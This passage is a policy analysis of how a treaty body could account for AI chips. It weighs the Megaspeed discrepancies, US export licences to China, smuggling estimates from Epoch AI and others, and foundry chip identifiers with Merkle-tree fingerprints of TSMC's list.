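Blackwells made up more than half of the imports, so both differences would really be larger if the two published counts come from the same visits. In that case, Nvidia's staff found at least 13,000 older chips that the import records don't explain. Megaspeed may have bought some within Malaysia, and customs wouldn't have recorded those sales. The staff may also have counted some servers twice, or Big Trade Data may have misread the models on some entries.

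The total gap is smaller than the shortage of Blackwells because a surplus of older chips offsets part of it. At about 2.5 H100e each, 63,000 Blackwells would be equivalent to about 158,000 H100s, well above Epoch AI's total gap of 111,000. This is a reason to keep a separate balance for each chip model.

### The other 50,000

Nvidia also gave American officials a count of the chips that its hardware partners had sold to Megaspeed. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg found this count was 50,000 too low. The published accounts don't identify these as the same 50,000 chips that the site visits missed.

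If they are the same chips, the explanation could be simple. Nvidia's partners might have reported selling 86,000 chips, and Nvidia's staff might then have found 86,000. Nvidia could truthfully have said that everything on its list was in place, even though the list was missing 50,000 chips. In the nuclear inspectors' terms, Nvidia would have confirmed that the list was correct without testing whether it was complete.

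The two groups could also overlap only partly or not at all. But the figures can't be added to show that 100,000 chips were missing, because one describes an error in Nvidia's paperwork, the other describes a difference between customs paperwork and hardware, and a single chip could appear in both.

### What Nvidia's visits could establish

Nvidia's statements about its visits became somewhat more cautious. In October 2025, it told the Times that its staff had visited that week and "found no evidence of diversion". In mid-November, it said that the chips its partners had shipped were "where they are supposed to be". By mid-December, it said it had identified "substantially" all of the products and planned to visit again.

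"Substantially" could still leave thousands of chips missing. If Nvidia had found 99% of the 136,000, 1,360 would have remained missing, and if it had found 95%, 6,800 would have. Nvidia said in December that it had checked additional warehouses that held the missing hardware, but did not say how many chips it found there. An official said the hardware had not gone to China, but declined to say whether the number of stored chips matched the number still missing. Those checks may well have accounted for all the remaining chips, but nobody outside Nvidia can tell from its public statements.

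Two of the eight data centre operators that Nvidia said it had visited told Bloomberg that they held no Megaspeed hardware. Nvidia declined to comment. The operators may not have known who owned the servers, for example if another tenant had sublet the space. Megaspeed could also have moved the hardware after Nvidia's visit. If neither explanation is right, part of Nvidia's count is wrong. If the 86,000 chips were spread evenly over the eight operators, these two would account for 21,500, and removing those would raise the gap to 71,500, or 53% of the imports.

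Megaspeed advertises only two data centres on its website. It may have left out space it rents from other companies, but a treaty body would want a complete list of sites before it counted any chips.

Even a careful count is accurate only for the day it takes place. In September 2024, an American export control official visited Megaspeed's Malaysian data centre and found Nvidia hardware still in boxes. According to the Times, this worried officials because some companies show hardware to inspectors and later ship it elsewhere. Servers can also look complete after someone has removed the valuable parts. Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling* reports that American authorities had found smugglers removing AI chips from servers after an inspection, though not at Megaspeed.

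American officials were relying on a count by Nvidia, which had an interest in the result. It was checking a customer that had bought billions of dollars of its products, and a bad result could have exposed its own compliance failures. This doesn't mean the visits were dishonest. Nvidia also depended on server makers to tell it what they had sold.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its software to prove where their chips are, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Makes GPU Location Checks Mandatory for Non-US AI Cloud Providers*. The software should reduce the need to visit running data centres, but it can't locate chips that are switched off in a crate.

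### Possible explanations

| Explanation | Kind | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips were in warehouses | Innocent | A count of every warehouse, with serial numbers |
| They arrived after Nvidia's count | Innocent | Dates of the visits and deliveries |
| They moved between Malaysia and Indonesia, so customs counted them twice | Innocent | Export records from both countries |
| Megaspeed imported them for another owner or resold them legally | Innocent | Invoices and the new owner's equipment register |
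| Someone misread the customs entries | Innocent | Packing lists |
| Megaspeed or its customers sent them to China | Guilty | Freight records, or the chips themselves |
| Someone removed chips from servers after a visit | Guilty | Opening the servers and testing them |
| They were at an undisclosed site in Southeast Asia | Either | Leases and electricity contracts |

Late arrivals could explain only part of the gap. Malaysian records show Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips in November 2025. These are Blackwells, and Bloomberg's import total probably includes them. Even if Nvidia had finished its count before they arrived, about 32,500 chips would still be missing, or 27% of everything Megaspeed had imported earlier. Most of the other Blackwells had reached the region at least six months before Bloomberg published its findings.

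The chips could sit in a warehouse for six months, because building a data centre often takes longer than buying the chips for it. Nvidia also gave storage as the explanation, and this would be quite easy to check. If all 50,000 chips were in racks of 72, like one of the products on Megaspeed's website, they would fill about 700 racks. A small team could count those in a day if it could open the crates.

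Running 50,000 chips would take 75 to 115 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's allowances of about 1.5 kilowatts for an H100 and 2.3 for a B300. The largest allocation reported for a single Megaspeed site is smaller. Until early 2026, Megaspeed had either 64.8 or 68.4 megawatts at a Bridge Data Centres campus in Malaysia (Tom's Hardware's *Bain Capital's data center unit removes disgraced tenant* gives both figures), enough for fewer than 30,000 B300s. Running all the missing chips in secret would therefore take a larger site than this one, or several sites, and the landlords and electricity companies would know about them.

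SemiAnalysis, a semiconductor research firm, has tracked what it describes as a massive Megaspeed build-out across Malaysia. But its analysts could not get access to Megaspeed's cloud services to test them, according to Nanos, Nishball and Patel in *MegaSpeed*. A company's buildings and power lines show the maximum number of chips it could run, but not how many it has installed.

Some of Bloomberg's other evidence points towards China. In a 2024 Mandarin-language presentation to investors, Megaspeed said that Nvidia's largest cloud partner cluster had been built "in a specific area", without naming the area. Bloomberg also found a Chinese company that used the same branding and advertised jobs near a site in Shanghai, for work on restricted Nvidia chips. This is a good reason to inspect the Shanghai site, but it doesn't prove that any chips were there, let alone 50,000.

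The explanations would affect a treaty's national accounts differently. If Megaspeed had sold the chips to another company in Malaysia, Megaspeed's balance would have a gap, but Malaysia's would not. If someone had smuggled the chips from Malaysia to China, the gap would appear in Malaysia's balance even though China had the chips. China's balance would look normal because no customs office would have recorded their arrival. A treaty body should therefore be careful about treating a gap as evidence against the state whose accounts show it.

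### The November 2025 shipment

Nvidia says it banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June 2025. Its spokesman says the Commerce Department has since allowed Nvidia to send Megaspeed only parts and replacements. In October, Nvidia confirmed that Megaspeed had not placed new orders for months. Yet the 17,544 GB300s, worth about $787 million, entered Malaysia in November.

These facts don't necessarily contradict each other, because many of Nvidia's chips reach buyers through server makers. *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) suggests that the later chips may have come from Aivres. Nvidia could therefore have sold nothing directly to Megaspeed while customs recorded thousands of new chips.

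In December 2026, Reuters described internal Megaspeed records that might help to trace the shipment. They include an $804 million order for GB300 systems from a supplier linked to Inspur (Stanciuc, 2026, *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’*). The order is worth only about 2% more than the November imports, so the two could refer to the same goods, but no published report connects them. An invoice with serial numbers could show whether they match.

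The internal records cover 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, worth $13.3 billion in total. This is nearly three times the value of the known imports, but it doesn't measure how many chips Megaspeed received. The approvals include customer deposits, data centre agreements and loans as well as equipment orders, according to InternetUA's *Чипи Nvidia на $13,3 млрд для клієнтів із Китаю* (2026). The same machine could appear once when Megaspeed ordered it and again when a customer agreed to rent it.

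One approval was for the return of a $2.12 billion deposit on 615 systems to a subsidiary of Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. Another was for a $1.52 billion order of 440 Blackwell systems. Both work out at about $3.4 million per system, which suggests racks of 72 chips. At 72 chips each, the 440 systems would contain about 32,000 chips and the 615 systems about 44,000. The refund may mean that the 615 systems never arrived. If so, including them in Megaspeed's expected holdings could create a false gap of about 44,000 chips.

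The records don't identify who ended up using the equipment or show that any of it reached China. They also came from a company under investigation, so a treaty body would need to compare them with the suppliers' invoices.

### The investigations and Megaspeed's census

American investigators asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, shortly before Nvidia banned sales to the company, according to *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (EconoTimes, 2026). *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company* (Haslam, 2026) reports that the Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed a criminal investigation in mid-November 2026. The Commerce Department then placed Megaspeed and six affiliates on its Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance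 chips* (Shilov, 2026) attributes the listing to concerns about diversion to China. The listing is an administrative decision and doesn't prove that diversion took place.

Singapore's police are investigating Megaspeed for possible breaches of local law but have not specified them. Malaysia's trade ministry said in December 2025 that it had no clear evidence of violations. By November 2026, Malaysia was investigating whether a Megaspeed subsidiary had exported the AI hardware it had imported, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. Of all the inquiries, Malaysia's seems closest to supplying export figures, which Bloomberg's comparison lacked. Malaysia has required permits for exports and transfers of Nvidia chips since July 2025. Permits could document legal shipments after that, but many of the chips had arrived earlier, and a smuggler would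 not have applied for a permit.

Megaspeed says it has cooperated with American inspections. It has hired an American law firm to lead a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance with export controls, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). Megaspeed does not appear to have published a result by early December 2026.

A census could answer much of the question if it listed the serial number, location and owner of every chip, including those Megaspeed had sold or returned. A single total would be much less useful, because if the law firm reported 136,000 chips, nobody could tell whether they were the 136,000 in the customs records or included later purchases. The chips may also have moved since Nvidia's visits. Bridge Data Centres told its lenders in February 2026 that another company would take over Megaspeed's space,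 so a new count can't just repeat the old one.

Because Megaspeed is paying for the census, other governments would probably want to check it. They could pick serial numbers from Nvidia's and Aivres's shipping records, rather than from the census, and ask the law firm to show them those chips.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that computers with Nvidia chips were being smuggled into China but that Nvidia had complied with export controls (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). In a prepared statement, he denied that Nvidia had knowingly sold chips to companies that diverted them (CBS News, *Read Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's opening statement to the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

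Senators repeatedly asked how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and Huang did not give a number. McGuire calls these answers evasive, but also writes as if the diversion were already established, which it is not. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said he would demand that Nvidia preserve all related records (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Investigators had first asked for the sales records at least eighteen months earlier.

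### What a treaty body and journalists could each find out

Under the draft treaties, inspectors could have visited all of Megaspeed's sites and warehouses within a few days of each other, and sealed the crates they had counted. They could also have obtained Malaysia's export records and required Nvidia, Aivres and Megaspeed to hand over their serial numbers.

With those numbers, they could have checked a small random sample instead of counting every chip. If 50,000 of the 136,000 chips had left Megaspeed's sites, a chip picked at random from the shipping records would have had a 63% chance of still being there. The chance of finding all ten chips in a sample of ten would have been about 1% (0.63 to the power of 10). A missing chip could still have had an innocent explanation, such as a legal resale, but Megaspeed would have had to explain what happened to the chip with that serial number.

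The journalists had none of these powers, but they didn't need a government's permission. The Times visited sites in four countries and interviewed more than 30 people, including staff at Megaspeed's offices. Bloomberg checked Nvidia's account with the data centre operators, and Reuters obtained contract approvals that no customs office would have held. An international inspector might first have needed the host state's consent or a vote of the treaty body's council to do the same.

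People may also be more willing to speak to a reporter than to an official. Several of the Times' sources spoke anonymously about an investigation that was not yet public. A treaty body could use such reporting and leaked documents if its rules let it accept information from third parties, as the IAEA's board has done since 1993.

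## Exports to China: licences, smuggling cases and estimates of what went unrecorded

Megaspeed is one company, and its chips may never have left Southeast Asia. A treaty body would want to know how many foreign chips had entered China by any route. American licensing files cover the legal trade, but the only sources on the illegal trade are court cases, press investigations and researchers' estimates based on them.

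### Licences, shipments and arrivals

On 19 November 2026, the US House Foreign Affairs Committee published licensing records for AI chips that Nvidia and AMD wanted to sell to China. Its *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) gives totals of 3.4 million chips requested and more than 879,000 approved, and Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) gives the exact number approved as 879,868. The approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and covered Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X.

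A licence allows an exporter to send up to a set number of chips, but the exporter might send fewer, and the chips it sends might not enter the country. On 11 May the released records still listed the licensed chips as "approved, not shipped". In July a Commerce Department official, Jeffrey Kessler, told the committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", according to J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), which cites Reuters. Nvidia has since said that it stopped shipping H200s to China.

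| Count | Who has the record | Public figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chips requested | US licensing office | 3,444,160 |
| Chips approved | US licensing office | 879,868 |
| Chips shipped | Exporters, US customs | None |
| Chips that arrived | Chinese customs, buyers | None |

Nvidia's accounts give some idea of the third count. In November it reported $2.4 billion of quarterly revenue from sales of the H200 and related chips in China. That would be 80,000 to 110,000 chips, or about a tenth of the number approved, at the price of $22,000 to $30,000 per chip that Epoch AI assumed for an H100 or H200 in 2025. The fourth count also depends on the Chinese government. Industry analyst Patrick Moorhead blamed the limited sales on a lack of Chinese import approval.

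Counting licensed chips as imports would therefore be a serious mistake. If a treaty body added 880,000 chips to China's expected holdings and only 110,000 had arrived, an honest declaration would look 770,000 chips short. The two counts are easy to confuse. The released figures show that four companies the Pentagon links to the Chinese military were approved for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total approved. Inquisitr reports a complaint by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that such companies received over 30% of the AI chips sent to China, but nobody has published their share of the shipments.

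The number of chips requested is even less useful. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the January rule behind these licences, caps a product's shipments to China at half the volume its maker ships for use in the United States. Filling every request would have required American sales of about 6.9 million H200s and MI325Xs. Nvidia had sold only 4 million Hopper chips of all models outside China by late 2025, so most of these requests could not have led to a shipment under the rule.

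### What the January rule makes exporters record

The same rule creates records that would be valuable to a treaty body. An applicant must report how many units of the product it has already shipped to American customers. Before export, an independent American laboratory must test chips from every shipment to confirm that they match the application, though it may test a sample of each batch instead of every chip. The test results are better evidence of a shipment's contents than a customs entry that gives only a tariff code and a value.

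The testing must take place in the United States, so a chip fabricated in Taiwan enters the United States before it goes to China. Records of trade between Taiwan and China would not show it. The American balance would list it as an import and later as an export. If the export entry were missing, the United States would seem to be hiding chips it had sold.

Neither the count nor the laboratory test confirms who will use the chips. According to the committee, every application rated the risk of diversion as low. Yet Nvidia's applications listed two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, that the committee's chairman called "fake companies". Inquisitr notes that The New York Times had found both firms' offices empty. A false buyer has little effect on China's national balance if the real buyer is also in China, but it can make the chips much harder for an inspector to find.

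The public saw these files only because the committee used a special power to release confidential export data. The committee called this the most detailed disclosure in the history of the law concerned. To work out how much of each licence remained unused, a treaty body would need routine access to the licences and to the details that exporters file for each shipment, rather than occasional releases like this one.

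### The Supermicro indictment

In March 2026, federal agents arrested Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. Prosecutors charged him and two others with secretly diverting servers to China. Fortune (2026) reports that the indictment does not name Supermicro as a defendant.

Two dollar figures from the case are often confused. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, an unnamed Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. The indictment alleges that about $510 million of servers were diverted to China, but that figure covers only late April to mid-May 2025. It also alleges that most of Company-1's servers were diverted there, without giving a total. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips. At the same average price, $510 million would be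 about 16,000 chips. The indictment could therefore support an entry of either 16,000 or 80,000 chips, but its claims are still allegations.

Export records would not have revealed the scheme, because the servers' last journey, to China, was missing from them. Supermicro's servers went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Company-1, and the paperwork for those journeys could have been accurate about the goods and where they went. Even if two governments had compared their figures, as members of the Chemical Weapons Convention do, the figures could have matched.

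The gap would appear in Company-1's own country once someone compared its purchases with the servers it still had, but a quick count might not be enough. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) describes allegations of false documents and dummy servers, so inspectors would need to check serial numbers and run a computation on some of the machines.

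A simpler test is whether a buyer has enough electricity to run its chips. The indictment alleges that Company-1 could not have stored or used all the servers it was buying. At Epoch AI's allowances of 1.5 to 2.3 kilowatts per chip, running 80,000 chips would take 120 to 184 megawatts. Even before anyone knew of a crime, a treaty body with the sales records could have asked Company-1 where it planned to get that much power.

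An inspection by the vendor is weaker protection. A broker known as William arranged an order for a Chinese appliance company, and at $120 million the order was large enough to trigger a mandatory site visit by Nvidia's staff. Epoch AI nevertheless includes 2,400 chips from this broker among its smuggling cases.

### Estimating the total from known cases

Court cases and press reports cover only the smuggling that someone has discovered. In April 2026, Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from the number of chips diverted from the legal supply chain and from the number resold to users inside China. The two figures should be about the same, because a smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

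The diversion estimate starts with a list of alleged cases from 2024 and 2025. It then allows for allegations that are false or exaggerated, and for smuggling that nobody has noticed:

*smuggled chips = alleged chips × share of the allegations that are right ÷ share of smuggling detected*

The listed cases range from a college student with six chips to Company-1, and add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. The Supermicro case (141,000 H100e) and the Megaspeed case (111,000) make up 89% of the H100e total, and no court has established how many chips reached China in either.

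Epoch AI assumes that 50% to 100% of the Supermicro servers and 0% to 100% of Megaspeed's missing chips reached China. It also assumes that reports are about 80% accurate. Using the midpoints of those ranges and counting all of the smaller cases gives 191,000 H100e, which the 80% factor reduces to 153,000.

The final step is to divide by the detection rate. Epoch AI's central estimate of this rate is about 25%, with a 90% range of 10–80% in its text and 10–60% in one of its notes.

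| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million H100e |
| 25% | 610,000 H100e |
| 80% | 190,000 H100e |

This rough calculation comes close to the result of Epoch AI's full simulation, which has a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Almost all of the width of that interval comes from the detection rate, the input with the least evidence behind it. Epoch AI based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). It argues that catching a repeat smuggler is easier than intercepting a single shipment, because one arrest can expose years of earlier sales.

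If investigators have found a quarter of the smuggling, the central value, another 460,000 H100e went unnoticed, equivalent to more than three further schemes the size of the entire Supermicro allegation. Schemes that large would have to appear in vendors' invoices under some buyer's name. A treaty body with the invoices could list the largest buyers and ask each one to show its chips, which would leave it much less need to guess a detection rate.

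### Estimating it from the resale market

The second estimate starts from dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal:

*smuggled chips = number of dealers × chips sold per dealer ÷ share of smuggling that goes through dealers*

The dealer counts come from journalists. In mid-2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 dealers and spoke to 25 of them, while the New York Times found nearly 100 shops and spoke to 11. Epoch AI uses a range of 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and a wider range of 20 to 200 for 2025, when there was less reporting on their number.

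Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate. Some dealers sold a few dozen chips a month, and one described a single order for 2,000. Epoch AI usually estimates 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer a year, a range that spans a factor of almost 60. It raised the upper end to 40,000 for April to July 2025, when the United States had blocked sales of the H20, Nvidia's weakened chip for China. The Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion of smuggled chips were sold in that period, $400 million of them through one seller.

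Seventy-five dealers selling 1,600 chips each, roughly the middle of the 2024 ranges, would sell 120,000 in a year. Epoch AI assumes that about 82% of smuggled chips go through such dealers and that buyers arrange the rest themselves, which would raise the total to about 146,000. For both years combined, converted to computing capacity, its resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100e and a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

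Epoch AI then averaged random draws from the two estimates, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The resulting median is 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. Despite the weighting, this median is closer to the resale estimate, because both distributions have a long upper tail and occasional very high draws pull the averages up. For example, draws of 500,000 and 2 million average 1.25 million.

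Averaging also narrows the interval, because a high draw on one side is often paired with a low draw on the other. The narrower interval is reasonable only if the errors on the two sides are mostly independent. Five cases appear in both of Epoch AI's lists, but they total only about 9,000 H100e. There may be a larger overlap between the chips in the Financial Times report and those in the Supermicro indictment, since the newspaper repeatedly mentioned Supermicro servers and the dates coincide. Both sides also depend heavily on reporting by a few newspapers.

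### Three estimates with shared inputs

Two other groups have published comparable figures. Grunewald and Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the publication ChinaTalk, then made an estimate for 2025. Epoch AI compares them with its own medians and 90% intervals:

| | CNAS (2024), ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
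|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100e, both years | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The three analyses reach similar answers, but they are closely related. ChinaTalk used the CNAS estimate for 2024 as its starting point. Epoch AI's resale model takes its 2024 range for the number of dealers and its usual range for sales per dealer from CNAS. If CNAS had put a typical dealer's sales at twice the true figure, the error would have affected all three estimates. Only Epoch AI's diversion cases provide a largely separate check, and the total estimated from them depends on the assumed detection rate.

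ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 is also surprisingly narrow. Its upper end is about three times its lower end, compared with 45 times for the CNAS estimate it built on. Unless ChinaTalk had much better evidence for 2025, the interval probably understates the uncertainty.

The estimates differ more on computing capacity than on the number of chips. Epoch AI's two-year total is 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in H100e, because Epoch AI assumes smugglers dealt in newer models. For 2025, it assumes a roughly even split between Blackwells and older chips. A seized shipment or a list of serial numbers could test that assumption and would be easier to get than a count of all smuggled chips.

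### The effect on China's balance

Epoch AI describes 300,000 H100e as about a quarter of what China had bought legally or made at home by the end of 2025, which puts that recorded supply at about 1.2 million. Adding the smuggled chips brings the total to 1.5 million at the low end of Epoch's interval, 1.9 million at the median and 2.8 million at the high end. Smugglers would then have supplied 19%, 35% or 57% of China's capacity, respectively.

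If a treaty body used only the recorded supply, China could declare 1.2 million H100e and the books would balance, however many chips smugglers had brought in. Adding the median estimate of 660,000 to the expected holdings would not solve the problem:

| Amount smuggled in reality | China declares | Apparent gap | Actually hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.49 million (everything) | 370,000 | 0 |
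| 660,000 | 1.2 million | 660,000 | 660,000 |
| 1.6 million | 1.86 million | 0 | 940,000 |

In the first row, China declares its chips honestly, but the balance suggests it is hiding 370,000 H100e. In the last row, China hides enough chips for nine training runs of 100,000 H100s each, but the balance shows no gap. An estimate this uncertain can suggest where to look, but a treaty body should not enter it in the accounts as if it were a shipment.

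Counting chips instead of computing capacity would make the recorded trade look more complete than it is. Before the April 2025 ban, China had bought almost $18 billion of H20s. At $10,000 to $13,000 each, that is at least 1.4 million chips, three times Epoch AI's median estimate of the number smuggled. But H20s are much less powerful than H100s, so their combined capacity equalled that of only 220,000 H100s, a third of the estimated smuggled capacity.

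Exporters' sales records could help narrow the range. American records of China's imports omit smuggled Nvidia chips, but Nvidia or a server maker once sold those chips openly to someone. If every country declared its chips, the smuggled ones would show up as gaps between other countries' recorded imports and their declared holdings. By the earlier estimates, countries other than the United States and China hold about 3.6 million H100e. If another 660,000 had passed through them on the way to China, their recorded imports would exceed their holdings by about 18%. That gap would be large enough to investigate, provided those countries had joined the treaty.

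Chinese customs may also have useful records. Chinese law does not forbid selling the chips, even though American law forbids the trade, so some importers may have declared them as usual. Juniewicz compared customs data and found $3.2 billion more server imports in China's figures than exports in Malaysia's. If all of those servers held Nvidia chips at the average price in the Supermicro case, they would contain about 100,000 chips.

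China would have a reason to withhold such records, because American prosecutors could use them to trace suppliers. A treaty could reduce that risk by barring members from using declarations in export-control cases. The United States might find this hard to accept, but without it the opening inventory would leave out perhaps a third of China's computing capacity.

### New records from Southeast Asia

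Epoch AI's estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. This is right for checking declarations, because the country where the chips are located should declare them. Until recently the American government had few records of such rentals. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export.

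The November 2026 rule changes this for large rentals. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold at 12 million in "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. The draft treaties require declarations above 16 H100s, which means that many clusters covered by a treaty would fall below the American limit. The rule counts linked data centres together, which should make it harder to avoid by splitting a contract among several buildings.

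The rule also covers some chips already installed. A data centre that was renting this much capacity to such companies before 19 November has 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence if it wants to continue. Its application could help establish an opening inventory for Southeast Asia, where outsiders have had to rely on customs entries and site visits. The rule does not require a licence from data centres with other customers, and it exempts recommendation systems like those that online shops and social media companies use.

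For Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, the new licence requirement covers transfers inside the country as well as imports. If a Malaysian company legally resold servers to another company in Malaysia, the sale would leave a record, and an inspector could check whether it explained a gap. To help account for chips, the reports that suppliers file on exempt American-owned companies would need to give the chips' model, quantity and serial numbers, because a dollar total would have the same problems as the customs data.

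A licence of this kind would have shown only what Company-1 was allowed to receive. The Bureau of Industry and Security now expects exporters and data centres to investigate their customers' ownership, which may expose some front companies, but a buyer can still lie on a form. A record made by the importing country would be a better check. According to the Korean news report *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026), Malaysia announced in November that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and their use of high-performance chips. If that law required operators to register their chips, a treaty body could compare the American licences with the chips that had arrived and were still there.

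## Chip identifiers: matching individual chips to the foundry's list

A balance of totals can't reveal chips that a state has smuggled in and not declared. But if every chip contained a unique number, and nobody could secretly edit the foundry's list of the chips it had made, the smuggled chips' numbers would be on that list but on no state's declaration. A treaty body could then look for those particular chips.

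### The number in the die

IEEE 1149.1, an industry standard from 2013, defines an electronic chip ID (ECID). Naci Cankaya explains how it works in *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*. During the wafer test, the foundry blows a pattern of tiny fuses in each die. The pattern typically encodes the production lot, the wafer and the die's position on it, for example lot 4417, wafer 12, column 7, row 3. An inspector can read the ID by connecting an inexpensive adapter to test pins on the circuit board, without opening the chip's package.

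Blown fuses can't be restored, so someone trying to cheat could spoil an ID by blowing more fuses, but to change it to a chosen number they would have to open the package and rebuild the circuit with a focused ion beam. Cankaya expects that a laboratory could detect this.

Copying an ID would be easier, because the number isn't secret. A rigged board could give the inspector the ID of a chip that was somewhere else. To prevent this, the chip needs a secret key that it can use to sign a fresh random number from the inspector, which is called attestation. According to Avellar's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), current chips have some capabilities of this kind.

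The foundry identifies each die separately, so a package with two logic dies has two IDs. Data centres buy whole servers, and the makers of packages, boards and servers usually add their own serial numbers. A data centre's equipment register is more likely to list those serial numbers than the die IDs. The treaty body would therefore need a table that links each die to its package, board and server, and operators would have to update it whenever a repair moved a chip to another machine.

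Only some of this is documented for AI chips:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| An ECID typically encodes the lot, wafer and position | Documented for chips in general |
| Software can verify a chip's identity | Documented for Nvidia GPUs that use its Fleet Intelligence tool |
| Every AI die from TSMC has an ECID or a similar number | Inferred |
| TSMC has kept a list of the numbers | Inferred |
| Companies can link the numbers to packages, boards and servers | Inferred |

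Cankaya writes once that TSMC has the list of chip identifiers "in all likelihood" and elsewhere that it "most definitely" does, but offers no confirmation from the company. Only TSMC could confirm this, but the inference is reasonable because a foundry can use the identifiers to trace defects and improve yields.

### A fingerprint of TSMC's list

Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of this list as soon as possible. In August 2025, Taiwan detained three people, including current and former TSMC employees, on suspicion of stealing process secrets. Investigators found more than 1,000 photographs of confidential screens. Cankaya argues that an insider with that kind of access might also be able to delete the records of smuggled chips. In a later dispute over who had which chips, either side could suspect that TSMC had changed its list under pressure. A fingerprint published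 before the dispute would help show whether the list had changed.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that a standard algorithm computes from data. If one character of the list changes, the hash changes completely, and in practice nobody can find a different list with the same hash.

Cankaya's proposal uses a Merkle tree, which combines many hashes into one. For a list of eight chips, TSMC would hash each chip's record, then join the eight hashes in pairs and hash each pair. That leaves four hashes, and repeating the step leaves two and then one, known as the root. TSMC would publish only the root. If it later deleted a chip's record, the remaining records would produce a different root.

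TSMC could also prove that chip C was on the list without revealing the other seven. It would give the inspector C's record and three hashes, one each for chip D, the pair A and B, and the group E to H. The inspector could recompute the root from these and compare it with the published one. A list of ten million chips would need only 24 hashes per proof, because doubling the list adds just one. TSMC would need to add a random value to each record before hashing it, because outsiders could easily guess IDs made of wafer numbers and positions.

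Websites' security certificates already rely on the same technique. Cankaya notes that a public system has logged more than 2.5 billion certificates since 2013. For chips, TSMC would publish a new root with each batch and keep the batch's size secret.

A matching root proves only that nobody has altered the list since TSMC published the root. If TSMC had left 200,000 chips off the list beforehand, the root would still match. Cankaya considers this scenario "somewhat contrived", because someone would have had to arrange secret production before governments had much reason to want it. The argument is good for chips made several years ago but weaker for chips made after treaty talks begin.

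The IDs would help expose some omissions from the list. If a wafer had room for 60 dies and the list included only 57 of them, TSMC should have test results for the other three. Omitting a whole production lot would not leave this kind of gap, so inspectors would also have to compare the list with the foundry's records of wafers started. They could also read the IDs of chips in data centres and ask TSMC to prove that each was on the list. A genuine TSMC chip missing from the list would show that the list was incomplete.

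The fingerprint also doesn't show where the chips went. TSMC could have listed every die it made for Sophgo without knowing that Huawei would use them. Cankaya treats finding out who last had a missing chip as a separate task, and cites a 2019 design by Zhang and Guin in which each company in the supply chain signs for the chip's ID when it hands the chip over. This would provide the chain of custody that the draft treaties call for.

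TSMC's list would cover only TSMC's dies. SMIC would need to publish its own, and China's rivals would have more reason to doubt that it was complete.

### Which list to draw from

In Baker's hypothetical treaty, inspectors draw identifiers from the state's own declaration, which tests correctness but can't expose chips that the state never declared.

If inspectors draw their sample from the foundry's list instead of the state's declaration, chips the state omitted are as likely to be picked as any others. The state has to show any that are picked, so the same procedure tests whether the declaration is complete.

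The probabilities work as they do in Baker's formula. If f is the share of chips on the foundry's list that the state can't or won't show, the chance that n random draws pick only chips it can show is (1 − f)ⁿ, so:

*chance of finding at least one missing chip = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ*

If 1% of the chips are missing, 299 draws give 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 95%. For a list of a million chips:

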